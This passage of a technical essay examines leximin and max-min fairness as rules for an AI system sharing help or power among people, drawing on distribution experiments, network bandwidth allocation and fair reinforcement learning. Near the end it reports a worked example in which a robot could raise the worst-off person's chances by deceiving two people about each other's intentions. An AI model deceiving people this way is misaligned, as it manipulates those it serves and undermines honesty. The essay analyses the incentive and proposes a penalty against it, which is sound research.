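Frohlich and Oppenheimer think their results have moral weight because people who don't know their own position have to reason impartially. They found that students' backgrounds did little to explain which rule a group chose, even though the Polish students lived under a communist regime and the American students under Ronald Reagan. This is decent evidence that a floor appeals to people in more than one political culture, but it doesn't show that a floor is right, since impartial people can still make mistakes.

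They can also leave people out. The students in these groups could all read a booklet, pass a test and argue their case. A bad draw could make one of them poor, but it could not make them a newborn or put them in an irreversible coma like Dan. The hardest cases for a worst-off-first rule involve people who gain little or nothing from help, and none of these students risked becoming one of them.

The experiments also tested small groups of two to five people. Giving one guest a slightly better drink at the other's expense doesn't show that someone would take most of the options of 999,999 people so that one person could gain a tenth of a bit. The even split when each extra mark for the poorest cost four suggests that many people would stop favoring the worst-off well before that point.

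The rule people choose for sharing out new money is also weak evidence of their views on taking away what people already have. *Preferences over Income Distributions* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2007) reviews experiments in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. In the standard version, people give away about a fifth on average. When they had earned the money in a quiz and decided anonymously, at least 92% gave nothing. People may be just as protective of options they already have, and an AI system that follows leximin would sometimes have to take those away.

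The experiments differ most from the real problem at the top of the distribution. Only ten of the 81 groups chose to limit the difference between rich and poor, including the three that combined a limit with a floor. Tolerating a large difference makes sense in a laboratory, where a student who wins a few extra dollars can't use them to control the other four group members. The earlier example of the company owner shows why tolerating large differences in power could be dangerous. The popularity of a floor without a ceiling for income is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the same rule for power.

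Popular views still matter, because people will live under whatever rule an AI system follows. If most of them want a floor, a designer who imposes strict leximin needs a better reason than a thought experiment about what they would choose. To learn how people want power to be distributed, researchers could have participants divide options instead of dollars, let them choose between a floor, maximin and maximizing the sum, and vary how many people lose when one person gains. They could also let participants with many options block the choices of those with few, and test whether groups still reject a ceiling.

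## What does network engineering show about max-min fairness?

Network engineers use leximin, which they call max-min fairness, to decide how fast each user of a crowded network may send data. They have used it on a far larger scale than any experiment with money or drinks.

A flow is a stream of data from one sender to one receiver, and its rate is the amount of data it carries per second. The rates in a network are max-min fair if no flow's rate can be raised without lowering that of another flow whose rate is equal or lower. *On Determining the Fair Bandwidth Share for ABR Connections in ATM Networks* (2016) describes a way to reach such rates: give the "unhappiest source" as much as possible, set it aside and repeat for the rest.

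*A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) explains that if max-min fair rates exist, they are the only leximin optimum. It proves that such rates exist whenever the set of possible outcomes is closed, bounded and convex (convex means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible). Bandwidth meets this condition because engineers can divide it as finely as they like.

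When help can't be divided, the leximin outcome may not be max-min fair. In the earlier example, a single training place could leave Ana and Ben with (5, 9) or (11, 3) bits of power. Leximin selects (5, 9), but that outcome isn't max-min fair, because Ana could gain 6 bits if Ben, who has more than she does, lost 6.

### Water-filling

Engineers usually find max-min fair rates by water-filling. Le Boudec's *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (2021) works through an example with two links that can each carry 10 megabits of data per second (Mb/s). One flow crosses both links, one uses only the first, and nine use only the second.

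1. Start every rate at 0 and raise them all at the same pace.
2. At 1 Mb/s, the ten flows on the second link fill it. Freeze all ten.
3. Keep raising the one remaining flow. At 9 Mb/s the first link is full too, so freeze that flow and stop.

Giving all 11 flows 1 Mb/s would be more equal, but it would leave 8 Mb/s of the first link unused.

A link is a flow's bottleneck if the link is full and no other flow on it has a higher rate. Le Boudec proves that rates are max-min fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck, which gives a simple way to check them. A flow with a bottleneck can gain only if another flow on that link loses, and none of those flows has a higher rate.

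Water-filling also works well when someone, like Dan, has 0 bits whatever happens. If a cable breaks and a flow has no other route, the algorithm freezes that flow at 0 and continues allocating capacity to the rest.

### What a long route costs

Max-min fairness can substantially reduce total throughput when some flows use more of the network than others. In the standard example, a long flow crosses two links of capacity 1, and each link also carries one short flow.

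| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Maximum throughput | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Maximizing throughput gives the long flow nothing, because each unit it sends displaces one unit on each of the two links. Proportional fairness is a compromise that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the rates. If the long flow's rate is *x*, the sum is ln *x* + 2 ln(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 1/3.

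Suppose one long flow crosses *n* links of capacity 1, and each link also carries one short flow. Total throughput is (*n* + 1)/2 under max-min fairness, (*n*² + 1)/(*n* + 1) under proportional fairness and *n* at its maximum. For 100 links, that is 50.5, about 99 and 100. Max-min fairness gives the long flow half of every link, however many links it crosses, so each of the 100 short flows gets only the other half of its link. With nine long flows instead of one, every flow gets a tenth of each link it uses and the total falls to 10.9.

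### The case for proportional fairness

The mathematician Frank Kelly and his colleagues developed proportional fairness for networks in the late 1990s. Rates are proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other possible rates, the flows' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. Max-min fairness fails this test in the two-link example, because switching to proportionally fair rates lowers the long flow's rate by a third but raises the rate of each of the two short flows by a third.

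The rule also has an economic interpretation. Suppose every user spends the same amount, say 1, and capacity on each link is priced at 1.5 per unit. A user with a short flow can then buy a rate of 2/3. The long flow crosses both links, so its user pays 3 per unit and can buy a rate of 1/3. These rates exactly fill both links.

*Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* describes two kinds of algorithm that settle at proportionally fair rates without anyone needing to know the whole network. In one, senders average noisy feedback from the network. In the other, the links do the averaging and send more explicit information.

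Giving a smaller share to those who use more resources seems reasonable for data, but it is harder to defend for people who need a lot of help through no fault of their own. Suppose a disabled person needs support from 100 services, each of which has one other client who needs no other service. If capacity were shared as it is in the network, proportional fairness would give the disabled person about 1% of each service's capacity.

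### From throughput to max-min

In 2000, Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand proposed a family of rules that includes all three in the table. An α-fair allocation maximizes the sum of

*x*^(1 − α)/(1 − α)

over all flows, or the sum of ln *x* if α = 1. Virtamo, in *Fairness*, lists the main cases: α = 0 gives maximum throughput, α = 1 gives proportional fairness, and α = 2 minimizes the sum of 1/*x*, or the total time the flows would need to send files of equal size. As α grows, the rates approach max-min fairness. They never quite get there, and lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL point out that no utility function of this kind represents max-min exactly.

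In the example with *n* links, the long flow's rate is 1/(1 + *n*^(1/α)).

| α | Long flow, 2 links | Long flow, 100 links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

To bring the long flow up to 0.49, α must be about 17 with two links and about 115 with 100.

The soft minimum that Heitzig and Potham propose also belongs to the α-fair family. If *x* is a person's number of certain options instead of a flow's rate, an α-fair rule ranks outcomes exactly as the soft minimum does with ξ = α − 1. Their 2025 setting of ξ = 1 therefore corresponds to minimizing total delay (α = 2), and proportional fairness (α = 1) corresponds to the plain sum of bits (ξ = 0).

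Proportional fairness never leaves a flow with nothing, but the sum of bits can leave a person with no choice, because the two scales start at different points. The logarithm of a rate falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, so no gain to other flows can make up for leaving one with nothing. A person with no choice still has one option, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the loss is finite and gains to other people can outweigh it.

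Engineers also have their own reason to use this family. If a network's capacity doubles everywhere, they would naturally want every user's rate to double. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted alpha-fairness* (2013) shows that in many settings only α-fair rules, possibly with different weights for different users, do this. Heitzig and Potham's axiom about discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor plays a similar role.

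It is less clear what α measures. Lan (2019), in *Fairness*, considers it unclear what it would mean to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2, and shows how much measures of fairness can disagree by comparing rates of (1, 2, 3) with rates of (1, 10, 100). Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.33 and 0.01, so the first set looks 33 times as fair. Jain's index, which for *n* rates divides the square of their total by *n* times the sum of their squares, gives 0.86 and 0.41, so the first set looks only about twice as fair.

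Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, derived a family of measures that includes Jain's index from five axioms:

- **Continuity:** small changes in the rates change the score only slightly.
- **Homogeneity:** doubling every rate leaves the score the same.
- **Saturation:** the score for equal rates levels off as the number of users grows.
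- **Partition:** one can calculate the score of a whole system from the scores of its parts.
- **Starvation:** equal shares for two users are at least as fair as giving everything to one of them.

A measure that satisfies homogeneity would be a bad objective by itself, because it gives (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9) the same score. An α-fair rule also counts the total. If *T* is the sum of all the rates, then

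Σ *x*^(1 − α) = *T*^(1 − α) × Σ (*x*/*T*)^(1 − α).

The second factor depends only on how evenly the flows share the total. Raising α changes both factors, so it affects both how the rule measures evenness and how much the total counts. Raising ξ in the soft minimum does the same.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) also applies the α-fair family outside networks, to train teams of AI agents.

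### What real networks do

The simplest deployed method is fair queueing, in which a router gives an equal turn to every flow that has data waiting. The router counts flows, not people, so a user who opens ten flows gets ten turns. Fair queueing produces max-min fair rates on a single link, but Le Boudec shows that it can fail to do so when data crosses several links.

Suppose 11 flows share an 11 Mb/s link equally, so each gets 1 Mb/s. One of them continues over a link that could carry 10 Mb/s. The other ten continue over a link that can carry only 1 Mb/s in total, so they lose 90% of their data and end up with 0.1 Mb/s each. The single flow gets 1 Mb/s. Max-min fairness would also give the ten flows 0.1 Mb/s each, but it would give the single flow 10 Mb/s.

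The remedy is to limit how much data a sender can have in transit before the receiver confirms its arrival, which slows each sender to the rate its bottleneck link allows. Some older networks, such as IBM's SNA, combined such limits with fair queueing. Most of today's internet uses simpler queues, and senders slow down when the network signals congestion.

Local fairness also fails when a flow can use several routes. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, one sender has sole use of a link of capacity 1 and shares a second link of capacity 1 with another sender. Splitting the shared link equally gives them 1.5 and 0.5, but max-min fairness gives each 1. AI assistants could make the same mistake if each divided its help equally without knowing what people were getting elsewhere.

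Large companies avoid this by calculating rates centrally. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft does so for the network that connects its data centers. Demand changes constantly, so the system calculates new rates every five minutes. Exact methods solve nearly as many optimization problems as there are links, one after another, which can take tens of minutes or hours.

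While a network computes new rates, it may have to use the old ones, which give too little to users whose demand has grown and too much to others. On five hours of real traffic, Namyar and colleagues found that taking ten minutes instead of five to compute the rates reduced fairness by 20–60% and the total data carried by 10–30%. A quick approximation can therefore be fairer than an exact calculation that finishes late.

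For years Microsoft used an approximate method called SWAN. It raises flows toward a small rate, then toward twice that rate, then four times, and so on. At each stage it maximizes the total rate and freezes any flow that fell short at the stage before. Every flow ends up with between half and twice its max-min fair rate. If the largest request is 1,000 times the smallest, this takes about ten stages.

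Namyar and colleagues combined the stages into one calculation by giving the lower rungs of the ladder much more weight. In Microsoft's network, this was on average 2.4 times as fast as the old system, with fairness within 1%.

In theory, a similar trick can produce exact max-min rates. It involves sorting the rates from lowest to highest, multiplying them by 1, ε, ε² and so on for a small enough ε, and maximizing the sum. But with ε = 0.1, the thousandth flow has a weight of 10^(−999), and ordinary computer arithmetic can't handle numbers much smaller than 10^(−308). Sorting the rates inside the optimization also makes it slow.

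Shared computing clusters have the same problem with speed. In a test with 8,192 jobs competing for graphics processors, an approximate method was about as fair and efficient as an exact one, and about 100 times as fast. (Dominant resource fairness, the strategy-proof rule described earlier, is a form of max-min fairness for such clusters.)

### Why power is harder to share

These systems are good evidence that something close to leximin can run continuously for very many users, but much weaker evidence that it would work for human power.

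An approximation that is good enough for data may not be good enough for people. If SWAN's guarantee applied to numbers of options, someone who should have two options could end up with one, and so have no choice. An AI system also has to estimate power, whereas routers can count data exactly.

Demand limits how much capacity any one flow can take. Namyar and colleagues give each flow an imaginary link whose capacity equals its demand, so a flow with a demand of 2 Mb/s never gets more, and the rest goes to others. Power has no such limit unless designers set one, such as a power threshold. The network also limits how much others can lose when one flow gains. In the standard example, giving the long flow an extra unit takes at most one unit from each link it crosses. With power, raising one person's by a hundredth of a bit can lower everyone else's by several bits each.

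The deepest difference is that one person's power can depend on another's. Flows can affect each other too, but this need not cause problems. *Max-min Fairness in 802.11 Mesh Networks* (2010) shows that water-filling and the bottleneck condition still work for Wi-Fi devices that relay each other's data. But water-filling relies on free disposal, which means that you can always lower one flow's rate without having to lower any other's.

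Power can lack this property. In the earlier example, Chloe's work affects Ana, so that Ana can have at most 3 − (*t* − 5)²/100 bits when Chloe has *t* bits. If Chloe has less than 5 bits, reducing her power also lowers Ana's maximum. Water-filling raises them both to 2.96 bits, where Ana's power can no longer rise as fast as Chloe's. It then holds Ana at 2.96 bits and raises Chloe to 7.04 bits, the most she can have without pushing Ana lower.

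Leximin would give Ana 3 bits and Chloe 5. Many people would prefer the water-filling result, which gives Ana only 0.04 bits less and Chloe 2 bits more, but the algorithm is supposed to find the leximin optimum. Radunović and Le Boudec's more general method would find it by maximizing the lowest value directly at each step instead of raising everyone at the same pace. To use this method here, an AI system would need to know how every person's power affects everyone else's.

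## How can an AI system be trained to help the worst-off first?

A network operator can calculate max-min fair rates because it knows the capacity of every link. An AI system in a home or a public agency would usually have to learn the effects of its actions from experience, and the standard method for this is reinforcement learning. The system observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which brings a numerical reward and leads to a new state. Its return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

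A designer can define a separate reward for each person the system should help, so that every policy has one expected return per person. Under maximin, the best policy is the one whose lowest expected return is highest.

### Why planning one step at a time fails

Most reinforcement learning calculates the best return from any state as the reward for the next step plus the best return from the state after that, so the system can ignore how it reached that state. This works when the objective is a sum of rewards, but not when it is a minimum.

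*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with two objectives, which could be two people's returns. The first has already received 10 and the second nothing, and the system can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Adding (0, 10) is better for the worst-off, because it brings the totals to (10, 10) instead of (15, 5). But maximin picks (5, 5) if it is applied only to future returns. Including everyone's running total in the state fixes this, but the number of states grows quickly. With ten people and 100 possible totals each, it is multiplied by 10²⁰.

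The best policy may also have to randomize. Suppose one action gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and the other gives Ana 0 and Ben 1. Either action leaves one of them with 0, but choosing by coin toss gives each an expected ½. Many algorithms search only for deterministic policies, because in ordinary reinforcement learning some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Suppose a robot can help Ana or Ben, who live in separate houses, and it starts at Ana's. Each hour it can either help the person whose house it is at, which gives that person a reward of 1, or spend the hour driving to the other house. Rewards lose 10% of their value for each hour of delay.

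| Policy | Ana | Ben | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with Ana | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to Ben at once and stay there | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Leave Ana with a 10% chance each hour, then stay with Ben | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Recalculate the best plan every hour | 6.11 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Help Ana for six hours, then stay with Ben | 4.69 | 4.78 | 4.69 |

The third policy has the highest possible minimum. But if the robot redoes the calculation once it reaches Ben, Ana's earlier help no longer counts, and the new policy gives the robot a 10% chance of leaving him each hour. A robot that keeps recalculating moves back and forth between the houses, and Ben's return falls to 2.89. This is another form of the problem of repeated coin tosses.

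The last policy has to track time, but it achieves nearly the same minimum without relying on chance. Under the third policy, the robot has a 10% chance of leaving before Ana gets any help.

### Solving for the minimum directly

Linear programming can find the 10% in the third policy. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted number of times that the system takes action *a* in state *s*. Each person's return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the problem is to maximize *t* subject to

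Σ *r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *t* for every person *h*

Σ_a *x*(*s*′, *a*) = μ(*s*′) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s*′

*x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0.

Here *r*ₕ is the person's reward, μ(*s*′) is the chance of starting in state *s*′, γ is the discount factor and *P* gives the chances of moving between states. The second line ensures that the system is in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The policy takes action *a* in state *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of *x* over all actions in that state.

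Let *A* be the discounted hours of help for Ana, *B* those for Ben, and *D* those spent driving from Ana to Ben. Driving back never raises the minimum, so it has no variable here. Then *A* = 10 − 10*D* and *B* = 9*D*. These are equal when *D* = 10/19, so Ana and Ben each get 90/19, or about 4.74, discounted hours of help. The chance of leaving Ana in any hour is *D*/(*A* + *D*), which is 10%.

The program requires every transition probability as input, and it has at least one variable for every state. Forty on-off switches already produce about a trillion states.

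### An adversary who picks the worst-off

For larger problems, designers want to reuse ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes a single number. Giving Ana's return a fixed weight *w* and Ben's 1 − *w* doesn't work. The robot stays with Ana if *w* is above 9/19 and goes to Ben if it is below. At exactly 9/19 the two plans tie, so no fixed weight makes serving both better than serving only one.

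The solution is to let the weights move. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, set up a game between a learner, which chooses policies, and a regulator, which chooses weights. The learner maximizes the total return subject to a floor α for every group, and the game's payoff is

*V*_total + Σ λ_g (*V*_g − α),

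where *V*_g is the return of group *g* and λ_g is its weight. In the version that Eaton and colleagues tested, each round has two updates:

- The learner runs ordinary reinforcement learning with the average of the regulator's past weights.
- The regulator looks at the average of the learner's past policies and puts a fixed weight *C* on the group furthest below the floor, or no weight on anyone if every group has reached it.

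For pure maximin, one can drop the total and put all the weight on whoever has the lowest average return. In the robot example, starting from equal weights, the learner stays with Ana in four of the first eight rounds and goes to Ben in the other four. Their average returns are then 5 and 4.5, already close to 4.74 each. A gentler rule multiplies each person's weight by e^(−η*V*ₕ) after every round, for some small η, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

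The learner outputs a mixture of policies, and the robot follows one drawn at random. This treats people poorly here, because the robot either stays with Ana forever or leaves at once, so one of them is sure to get nothing. Eaton and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest penalizing shortfalls without giving credit for any surplus, so that a good result under one policy can't make up for a bad one under another. That would push the learner toward policies like the six-hour plan.

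The method's main advantage is that it can protect overlapping groups, such as older women with low incomes. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million such combinations. The regulator doesn't have to list them all, as long as it has an efficient way to find the worst-off group.

The experiment was much smaller. A simulated agent moved around a network whose nodes belonged to three groups, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Without a floor, the agent went to a node with a reward of 0.3 and stayed there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, all three groups reached that level within a few rounds. If we ignore travel time, the agent must spend 40% of its time in the lowest-reward group and 20% in the middle one to meet that floor, which lowers the total reward from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. The highest possible floor is about 0.055, which lowers the total to 0.16.

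The tested algorithm eventually reaches the right answer, but it can be exponentially slow in the worst case. Eaton and colleagues prove that other versions, which they did not test, converge faster.

### From maximin to leximin

If the robot also has to count Dan, who gains nothing from its help, the linear program finds *t* = 0 and accepts any policy. Leximin avoids this, but it requires solving several programs in turn:

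1. Find the highest *t* that everyone can reach.
2. For each person, check whether some policy would raise them above *t* without pushing anyone else below it.
3. Fix the people who can't be raised at *t*, then repeat the process for the rest.

The first round fixes Dan at 0, and the second gives Ana and Ben 4.74 each. Every round fixes at least one person. If each person could rise above *t* under some policy, a mixture of those policies would raise them all at once, and *t* would not have been the highest value. So *n* people need at most *n* rounds, although each round can involve many checks.

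Step 2 is sensitive to small errors when the system has to estimate returns. If an error makes it look as if Dan could gain 0.001, the system won't fix him at 0 and will pursue that gain before trying to help anyone else. None of the training studies described here used leximin itself.

### Smoother substitutes

A generalized Gini welfare function sorts people's returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, returns of 5 and 9 score 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8. With these weights, the score always equals 0.6 times the minimum plus 0.2 times the sum. A gain to the worse-off person counts four times as much as an equal gain to the other, however large the gap between them. Under a soft minimum, that ratio grows with the gap. Linear programs can still handle Gini functions, because the score is the lowest of several weighted sums, one for each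 way of assigning the weights to people.

Siddique and colleagues trained systems on such functions in three simulated tasks: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. They started with Envelope, an existing method with no fairness objective, and added fairness, then a memory of past rewards, then randomization. The table shows hypervolume, which measures how good and varied a set of policies is.

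| Method | Otters and abalone (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertisements (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Fairness added | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| With memory | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| With memory and randomization | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Memory and randomization clearly helped in the first two tasks. The differences in the third were much smaller than the variation between runs. But hypervolume does not measure fairness. Siddique and colleagues also report that their own methods had the highest welfare scores, but those were the only methods they had trained to maximize that score. The competing interests were species, resources and products, so this is at most indirect evidence about people.

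The α-fair rules from network engineering are another substitute. Xu and colleagues apply them to teams of learning agents by weighting each agent's potential improvement by

1/(ν + *V*)^α,

where *V* is the agent's expected return and ν is a small positive constant. If we ignore ν, an agent with a quarter of another's return gets 4 times the weight when α = 1 and 16 times when α = 2. The idea resembles the regulator's, but the weights change smoothly.

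Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of their method, no update lowers the team's fair objective. Any policies it settles on form a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the objective by changing its policy alone. (Two agents changing together still might.)

They tested α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two games. In CleanUp, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, so each agent gains by leaving the cleaning to others. In Common Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Higher values of α generally led to more equal results, but training became unstable above 1. The successful agents' weights fell to nearly zero, so training depended almost entirely on the agent that was learning worst, and if that agent got stuck, the updates became erratic. For one algorithm in CleanUp, they limited each policy change at α = 1.5 to a tenth of the size allowed at lower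 values.

This is discouraging for training an AI system to help the worst-off first. The soft minimum with ξ = 1 corresponds to α = 2, which is beyond the range Xu and colleagues tested. Training on human power may behave differently, but an objective with a high ξ may still be hard to learn, even though it is easy to specify.

### Taking turns

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had a language model write a program that controlled all the players in a ten-player version of Cleanup. An AI coding agent repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, feedback and tools, and kept any change that raised the chosen score, which was either the players' total return or the lowest individual return. The table gives averages over several runs, with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the programs.

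| Setup | Gemini: total per step | Gemini: lowest return | Sonnet: total per step | Sonnet: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
| Optimized for the total | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Optimized for the minimum | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

Optimizing the total left the worst-off player with less than before, because some players did all the cleaning. Optimizing the worst-off player's share instead reduced the total by only about 1% for Gemini's programs, but by about 18% for Sonnet's.

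In three of the four maximin runs, the players rotated between cleaning and picking apples, which shares the burden without leaving anything to chance, as the robot's six-hour plan does. In the fourth, they all switched between the two jobs together. None of the four runs that optimized the total had an explicit fairness mechanism. The model that wrote the programs got the idea of rotation from the coding agent, which put it in the instructions only when the score was the minimum rather than the total. The coding agent's own instructions never mentioned rotation.

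One program controlled all ten players, so no player could refuse a turn at cleaning. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) instead studies players who each pursue their own reward. A mediator learns to raise the lowest return by choosing who leads in each round, but it can't tell players what to do.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader who cooperates gets 2 and the follower gets 1. A leader who defects gets 3 and the follower loses 2. Over four rounds, a permanent leader who always defects ends up with 12 and the follower with −8. If the two players take turns leading, each ends up with 2 if they always defect and 6 if they always cooperate. The mediator takes past rewards into account, so it can let players who led fairly lead again. This incentive to lead fairly disappears in the last round, so the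 mediator can also threaten to move rewards between players at the end.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi tested two and four players, with five runs each. They report results close to the fairest possible in this game and the fairest possible in a version of Chicken. A mediator without the final threat did worse, because leaders could safely defect in the last round. The paper's convergence proof assumes that leading is always advantageous and that everyone knows how the game works. Both assumptions would often fail when people compete for an AI system's help.

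### When the reward is power

In all these methods, a person's reward depends on the current state and on what the agents do there. Human power also depends on what the AI system would do later. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who might want either. Under their 2025 measure with ζ = 2:

- If the robot always does A, or always does B, the person has 0 bits of power, because one goal is sure to succeed and the other is sure to fail.
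- If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess. Each goal has a 50% chance, so the person's power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit.
- If it labels the buttons and keeps its word, a person who never presses the wrong one has 1 bit.

Tossing a coin between "always A" and "always B" also leaves the person with −1 bit, although each policy alone gives 0. With ordinary rewards, a mixture of two policies gives each person the average of the two policies' returns. The linear program, the convergence proof for the adversary's game and the argument that leximin fixes somebody in every round all depend on this averaging, so designers lose all three guarantees when they apply these methods to power.

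Heitzig and Potham avoid one of the earlier difficulties by combining people's power at each moment before adding it up over time. Their robot's reward in state *s* is

*U*(*s*) = −(Σₕ *X*ₕ(*s*)^(−ξ))^η,

where *X*ₕ is 2 to the power of person *h*'s bits, or roughly the person's number of options. This is a single number for each moment, so the robot doesn't have to remember anyone's running total. But the number changes whenever the robot's policy changes, so training has to pursue a moving target.

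One proposed method trains the system in two phases. In the first, the system learns what each person would do to pursue each possible goal, allowing for habits, mistakes and fixed expectations about other people. It assumes that people expect it to act as badly as its promises allow. Because this model of human behavior doesn't depend on the system's eventual policy, the system can finish it before the second phase and then keep it fixed.

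In the second phase, simulated people pursue randomly chosen goals while the robot acts. The system uses these trials to jointly update its estimates of each person's chance of attaining each goal, the resulting power, and the long-term value of the robot's actions. The robot's policy then shifts toward the more valuable actions, which changes people's chances, and the cycle repeats.

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second. The randomness in the robot's choices helps here too, because it keeps a small error in one estimate from suddenly changing the whole policy.

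Even the model of human behavior can have several consistent solutions. In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between staying in a good situation and leaving it permanently, while the robot does nothing. At one level of rationality, the person's probability of choosing correctly could be 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. People who expect to choose badly later have less reason to choose well now, so each of these expectations would prove accurate. A system could therefore credit the same person with different amounts of power depending on which solution it found, and this could change who counts as worst-off.

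### One human behind a door

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in the gridworld from the introduction, where the robot fetched a key, opened a door for the human and moved aside in all five runs. They used tables of values instead of neural networks, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and a discount of 1% per step, and gradually made the robot's choices less random during training. In the values the robot learned, the human's power rose most when new parts of the grid became reachable.

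With only one human, the plain sum, the soft minimum and maximin would all have ranked the robot's options identically at any given moment.

One reason for caution is that a robot can sometimes lower the total penalty by deceiving people, as in a two-person case that Heitzig and Potham worked out by hand. Each person has one goal and can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability ¾. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability ⅓ and the other is sure to succeed. If both defect, each succeeds with probability ⅙. If their beliefs about each other are accurate, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot makes each falsely believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, and the lowest chance of success rises from ⅓ to ¾. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total penalty falls from 10 to about 3.6.

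The robot thus has an incentive to deceive both people, as it would under maximin or the plain sum. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system for any gap between what people believe about each other and what they actually do.

A slightly larger grid could test aggregation directly. Suppose Ana can reach 2 cells and Ben 8, and the robot has time to open only one door. Opening Ana's door would let her reach 4 cells in total, and opening Ben's would let him reach 32. The sum of bits favors Ben, because he would gain 2 bits and Ana only 1. The soft minimum with ξ = 1 favors Ana, because opening her door lowers the total penalty by 0.25 and opening his lowers it by only about 0.09. Disempower-Grid already has two simulated people and would allow harder versions of this test, in which opening one person's path blocks the other's.
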